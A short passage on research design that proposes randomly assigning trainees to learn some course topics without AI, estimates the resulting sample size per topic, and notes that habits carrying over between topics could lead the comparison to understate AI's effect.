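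Trainees could also divide the AI-free training by topic. If 100 trainees studied ten topics and each learned three of them, chosen by lot, without AI, every topic would have about 30 people who had learned it that way. By the calculation above, that is about enough to detect the 15-point gap if each person judged ten cases. No one would lose the tool for more than a third of the course. The weakness is that habits carry over between topics. Someone who uses AI in seven topics may have less patience for learning the other three without it, and the comparison would then understate how much AI affects people who use it for everything.
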